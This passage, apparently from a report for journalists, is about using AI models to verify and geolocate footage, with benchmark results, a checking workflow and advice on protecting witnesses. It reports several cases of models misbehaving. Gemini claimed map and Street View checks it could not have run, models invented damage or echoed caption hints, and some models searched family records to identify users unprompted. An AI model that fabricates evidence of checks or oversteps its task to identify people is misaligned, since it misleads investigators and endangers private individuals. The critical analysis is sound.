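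An assistant should therefore decline to judge an image when it has only the image's appearance to go on, but not when good outside evidence exists. If the outside evidence is weaker, the assistant should report it and say whether it suggests the image is real or fake. Overconfidence is currently a larger problem than unnecessary refusal. Grok declined to judge only about 2% of the posts, and only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link.

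The developers' published rules support parts of this approach. OpenAI referred NPR to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, under which they were to use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. The guidance on sources fits the graves photograph well, but emphasising scientific support is of little use for a picture that no scientist has studied. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

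Anthropic told NPR that Claude should note when claims are disputed and when sources "may conflict or carry a particular viewpoint". Following that rule would have required Claude to mention the Iranian government's role in distributing the photograph. The rule needs careful application, because a chatbot can give a source's bias too much weight or too little. In its answer about Kabul, Grok treated a source's bias as a reason to call real footage old, whereas NPR found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones.

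xAI's documentation, as Mahadevan quoted it to ASL19, calls one of the company's vision tools an "experimental playground rather than a precise tool". That is a fair description of what Grok did with the school video, but the users who asked where it was filmed got three places, each stated as fact.

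## Investigators using AI models to locate and sort footage

A model's wrong guess about where a clip was filmed does less harm when it goes to an investigator, who can test it before publishing, than when a chatbot posts it to thousands of people. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, said in April 2025 that models had become dramatically better since 2023 at working out where and when images were taken. He compared them to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster, though the cook still has to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

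### Holiday photographs, Flickr pictures and Street View

In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photographs, taken on every continent, and scored the answers from 0 to 10. It used Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, as the control. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored highest.

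Bellingcat repeated the trial in August with 24 models, leaving out five photographs it had since published. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode now came first, while GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high. Only AI Mode named the right town for one photograph, which showed a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Many older models placed the photograph in Scheveningen, a better-known Dutch resort whose wheel stands on a pier, and two versions of GPT-5 placed it in France.

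A much larger test came in September 2026 with Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*. Researchers asked models to identify where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without searching or reading metadata. They had first removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups.

| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
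| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

For comparison, top players of GeoGuessr, an online game where players guess locations from Google Street View, had a median error of 151 km in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around each scene.

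An error of 37 km is small for a single photograph, but a circle of that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, and investigators need to find one street or hillside. The answers within 1 km are more useful because a circle of that radius covers only about 3 square kilometres, which a person can search on a satellite image.

Investigators also need a model to give reasons they can check. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 explanations of 500 Street View scenes from three expert players, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion. Casapu named the right country 97% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, did so 91% of the time. The models' explanations were weaker than the experts'. On a 100-point scale of agreement with an expert's explanation, other experts averaged 57 and GPT-4.1, the best model on this measure, scored 44. A model given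 only the name of the place scored 18, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model given the picture, scored only 22.

Models invented evidence even when they identified the right country. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine and claimed that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, though it had no access to tools. It placed a Czech road in Germany because of a roadside post it described as the standard German design. Casapu uses similar but better clues. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes him telling Spain from northern Portugal by flat, wide signposts, which anyone can look for in the picture.

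### Dark clips from towns without street imagery

*Pinpoint* (2026) notes that Flickr test sets over-represent densely populated, English-speaking places. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found large regional gaps in the training data for image models. These gaps may help explain why models in *Where on Earth?* (2025) scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. Web search did not reliably help the models when a picture contained few clues.

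Street View tests also have geographic gaps. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, found few usable locations in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, largely because there is little or no Street View imagery there. They let 23 models turn, zoom and move through scenes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the equivalent of a 207 km error on championship rounds, compared with 70 km for the better human player in each round.

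Night footage also lacks many of the clues that experts use. The expert players studied by Talreja and colleagues relied most on infrastructure and vegetation, and often on details so small that the models missed them, such as distant signs or poles beside a road. Darkness and compression would hide these details first. Restricting the view also lowers some models' scores far more than others'. When Mao and colleagues cut each view to its top or bottom half, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. This is relevant to footage filmed with the phone held low, though the Street View pictures used in the test are much sharper than most such clips.

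The benchmark also gives no points for "I do not know", which is often the right answer about a dark clip. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 scored poorly in part because they often declined to answer. On one set of locations, they averaged more points per answered scene than GPT-5.4, which answered every time. They may have answered only the easier scenes, but an investigator would want a model to do that.

Specialised geolocation programs may lose even more accuracy outside a benchmark. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined five test sets. In four of them, between 56% and 98% of the pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the programs' reference collections. A program could therefore match a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When the researchers kept photographers in the test sets out of the reference collections, the country accuracy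 of one program, PLONK, fell from 73% to 47%, and general models that don't use these collections rose to the top of the ranking. A witness posting from a new, anonymous account would have no earlier pictures for a program to match.

None of this measures how well a model can locate a clip of a killing. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests don't closely reproduce the task of finding a location in a sparsely populated battlefield, and leaves that to future research. Newsrooms could run such a test with clips they have located but never published. The Mahbere Dego footage would be a poor choice because a model could recall what Bellingcat wrote about it.

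### Keep the caption out of the question

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, tested five AI models on street photographs from 30 cities, adding hints such as "I took this photo near X". The hints were true, but the places they named were up to 6 km away. At sites the models could rarely identify unaided, when the hinted place was up to 3 km away, their answers were typically exactly as far from the true location as the hinted place, as they would be if the models had repeated the hint. Warning the models that the hint might be wrong improved accuracy only where the photograph contained enough clues. Making them fill in a checklist of visual evidence did not help.

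In a second test, models were asked whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. They answered yes for 70% of the true places and 38% of the false ones. By the odds rule, if a place has an even chance of being correct, a yes raises that chance to only 65%. The models gave a confidence of at least 80% for most of their wrong yes answers.

An investigator should ask the model for possible locations before mentioning the town named in the caption. If asked "Is this El Fasher?" about a dark clip, the model may only repeat the location in the caption.

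### Craters, bomb damage and large archives

AI is more clearly useful for finding one simple thing in a large amount of material. Early in the Gaza war, the New York Times used a model to scan satellite images of areas Israel had designated as safe. Malachy Browne told the Reuters Institute that it found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. A reporter then checked each one to rule out old craters and water towers. These checks could remove false alarms but not find craters the model had missed, so the verified total is best read as a minimum.

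Browne said that AI has more trouble with complex shapes that vary in appearance. It can still search a week of CCTV footage for moments when something moves or a chosen object appears. Investigators could use the same method to find frames that may contain rifles or uniforms. The Times also worked with a computer vision company to trace a Chinese surveillance balloon in satellite images, from shortly after its launch until it reached North America.

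Asking a general model whether a satellite image shows damage is riskier. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on images from 43 disasters. The models wrongly reported damage 7.4% of the time when shown intact buildings. Naming the place raised that to 12.6%, and adding the date of the disaster raised it to 21.6%. When the question included both, the models reported damage in 9% of answers about a plain grey image.

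Naming a place with no well-known disaster had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to 2.5%, but the models detected only 54.5% of real damage, down from 68.5%. So a model might report destruction in a famous war zone partly because of its training text, and miss it in a village that few people have written about. Before-and-after pairs, which should make the task easier, tripled the effect of naming the place.

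Leaving out the place name is a sensible precaution, but models can also guess the place from the image. They reported damage in 46% of their answers about images of Khartoum, and recolouring these images to resemble Rotterdam made almost no difference. Telling models to rely only on visible evidence reduced the effect of the place and date from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but they then missed much more real damage. A newsroom could measure false alarms by mixing in images of places it knows to be intact, without saying which they are.

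Software can also group copies of a clip, so that investigators don't mistake reposts for corroboration. A person should look through each group before discarding anything, because two clips filmed side by side may look like copies but be independent evidence. Machine transcripts can help a speaker of the dialect find where someone gives a date or names a unit, but that person should listen to the recording before anyone quotes it. In the longer Tigray clip, mishearing one number could have led investigators to accuse the wrong brigade.

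Using AI models to search archives of posts could save investigators a lot of time. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse a typical set of simulated social media posts, which contained about 37,000 words. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read them.

### Three candidates and a log

A fluent explanation can make a wrong location look well supported. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a photograph of a harbour in Sicily. Asked to reason step by step, it cited an arched building, palm trees and common vans as evidence for Tyre, in Lebanon. With a different prompt, it gave reasons for placing the harbour in Crete. For another photograph, Di Gisi and colleagues write that the model checked its clues against maps and Street View. The set-up they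 describe includes no such tools, so the model may have invented those checks, as Gemini did with the Ukrainian scene.

A safer method is to let the model suggest places and have a person decide. Suppose a newsroom receives a clip of soldiers firing from a truck at dusk. The investigator chooses a frame with a water tower, a minaret and a bend in the road, crops out the people and asks the model for three possible places. For each place, the model must list features that would be visible in a satellite image and one finding that would rule the place out.

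Before opening a map, the investigator checks that the features the model listed are in the frame. If the model lists a railway that isn't visible, the investigator crosses it out.

The investigator next measures the angle between the tower and the minaret as seen from the camera. If the lens covers 65 degrees across a frame 1,920 pixels wide, with the tower in the centre and the minaret 600 pixels to its right, the angle is about 22 degrees. The investigator then draws lines on the satellite image from the likely camera position to both structures and compares the angle between those lines with the one measured from the footage.

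| Candidate | Tower and minaret | Angle | Other findings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | Both present | 51° | Road is straight | Rejected |
| Town B | Tower only | None | No minaret in an image from the week before | Rejected |
| Town C | Both present | 23° | Road bends in the right place; a walled yard also matches | Probable |

The walled yard is particularly good evidence if it was not in the model's output, because then it can't be a detail generated to support the model's answer. The team should test the town in the caption the same way as any other place. A colleague should repeat the comparison without seeing the first decision. If none of the three places matches the clip, the log should say that the team has not located it.

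The log should record the file's hash, the frame, the model and its version, the exact question and the full answer. It should also record the dates of the satellite images and who accepted or rejected each place, with the reason. Other people may not be able to run the same model later. OpenAI, for example, removed access to o4-mini-high soon after it won Bellingcat's first trial. The log should include rejected places because the chance of a false match rises with the number of places tried. If one wrong town in 20 would pass the angle test by luck, a team that tries 40 wrong towns should expect about two false matches.

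The date needs separate work. In the Tow Center's test of chatbots, described by CJR, models identified places more often than dates.

### Protecting the person who filmed

As with an online detector, uploading a leaked clip to an online model gives the company a copy, which a court could order it to hand over. Even with the metadata removed, the view from a window can reveal which window the clip was filmed from. If the team uses an online model, it can reduce the risk by sending a single still without faces, or only the skyline. The team also needs to protect its log, which may record exactly where the witness stood.

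Running a model offline keeps the file on the newsroom's own computers. Brad Samuels of the investigative group SITU Research told CJR that his team is considering what security rules should apply to a tool that uses Gemini and to one that uses an offline model. Offline models can be much less accurate. Di Gisi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro named the exact place in unpublished photographs, mostly from Europe, 66% of the time, while two small models on a local computer did so 22% of the time. Kimi K3 is a stronger open-weight model, but Chen and colleagues used it through an outside service, although they ran ten other open models themselves.

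The offline model is still the better choice for a sensitive clip because its wrong suggestions waste an investigator's time, whereas an exposed file could lead police to the person who filmed it.

Security services can use the same models. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) warns of stalking and surveillance. Anthropic's timed test used simulated posts from invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, and the task included identifying which accounts belonged to the same person.

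Written messages can reveal a location too. Anthropic gave models a week of old Twitter posts from each of 1,697 users, and at least one model reliably placed 135 of them within 1 km of their estimated home. Most of these 135 users had mentioned a street, a venue or a university building, but 17 were located through less direct clues such as slang, local events or transit lines. Models also tried to identify users without being asked to. For example, two models searched surname or family records after reading a user's memorial to a grandmother. An investigator who gives a model both a witness's messages and web access could accidentally trigger a similar search.

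Anthropic has added filters against such misuse of its own service, but they can't stop someone from running an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which placed almost as many photographs within 1 km of where they were taken as Claude Opus 5 did. The police may also have phone records and officers who know the town.

Newsrooms should therefore assume that the authorities may be able to locate any published clip with recognisable surroundings. Withholding a town's name, as Human Rights Watch did for the Iranian clip filmed from an apartment building, gives the witness less protection if the published frames still show the view. Cropping out the background would protect the witness better but would remove what other investigators need to check the location.
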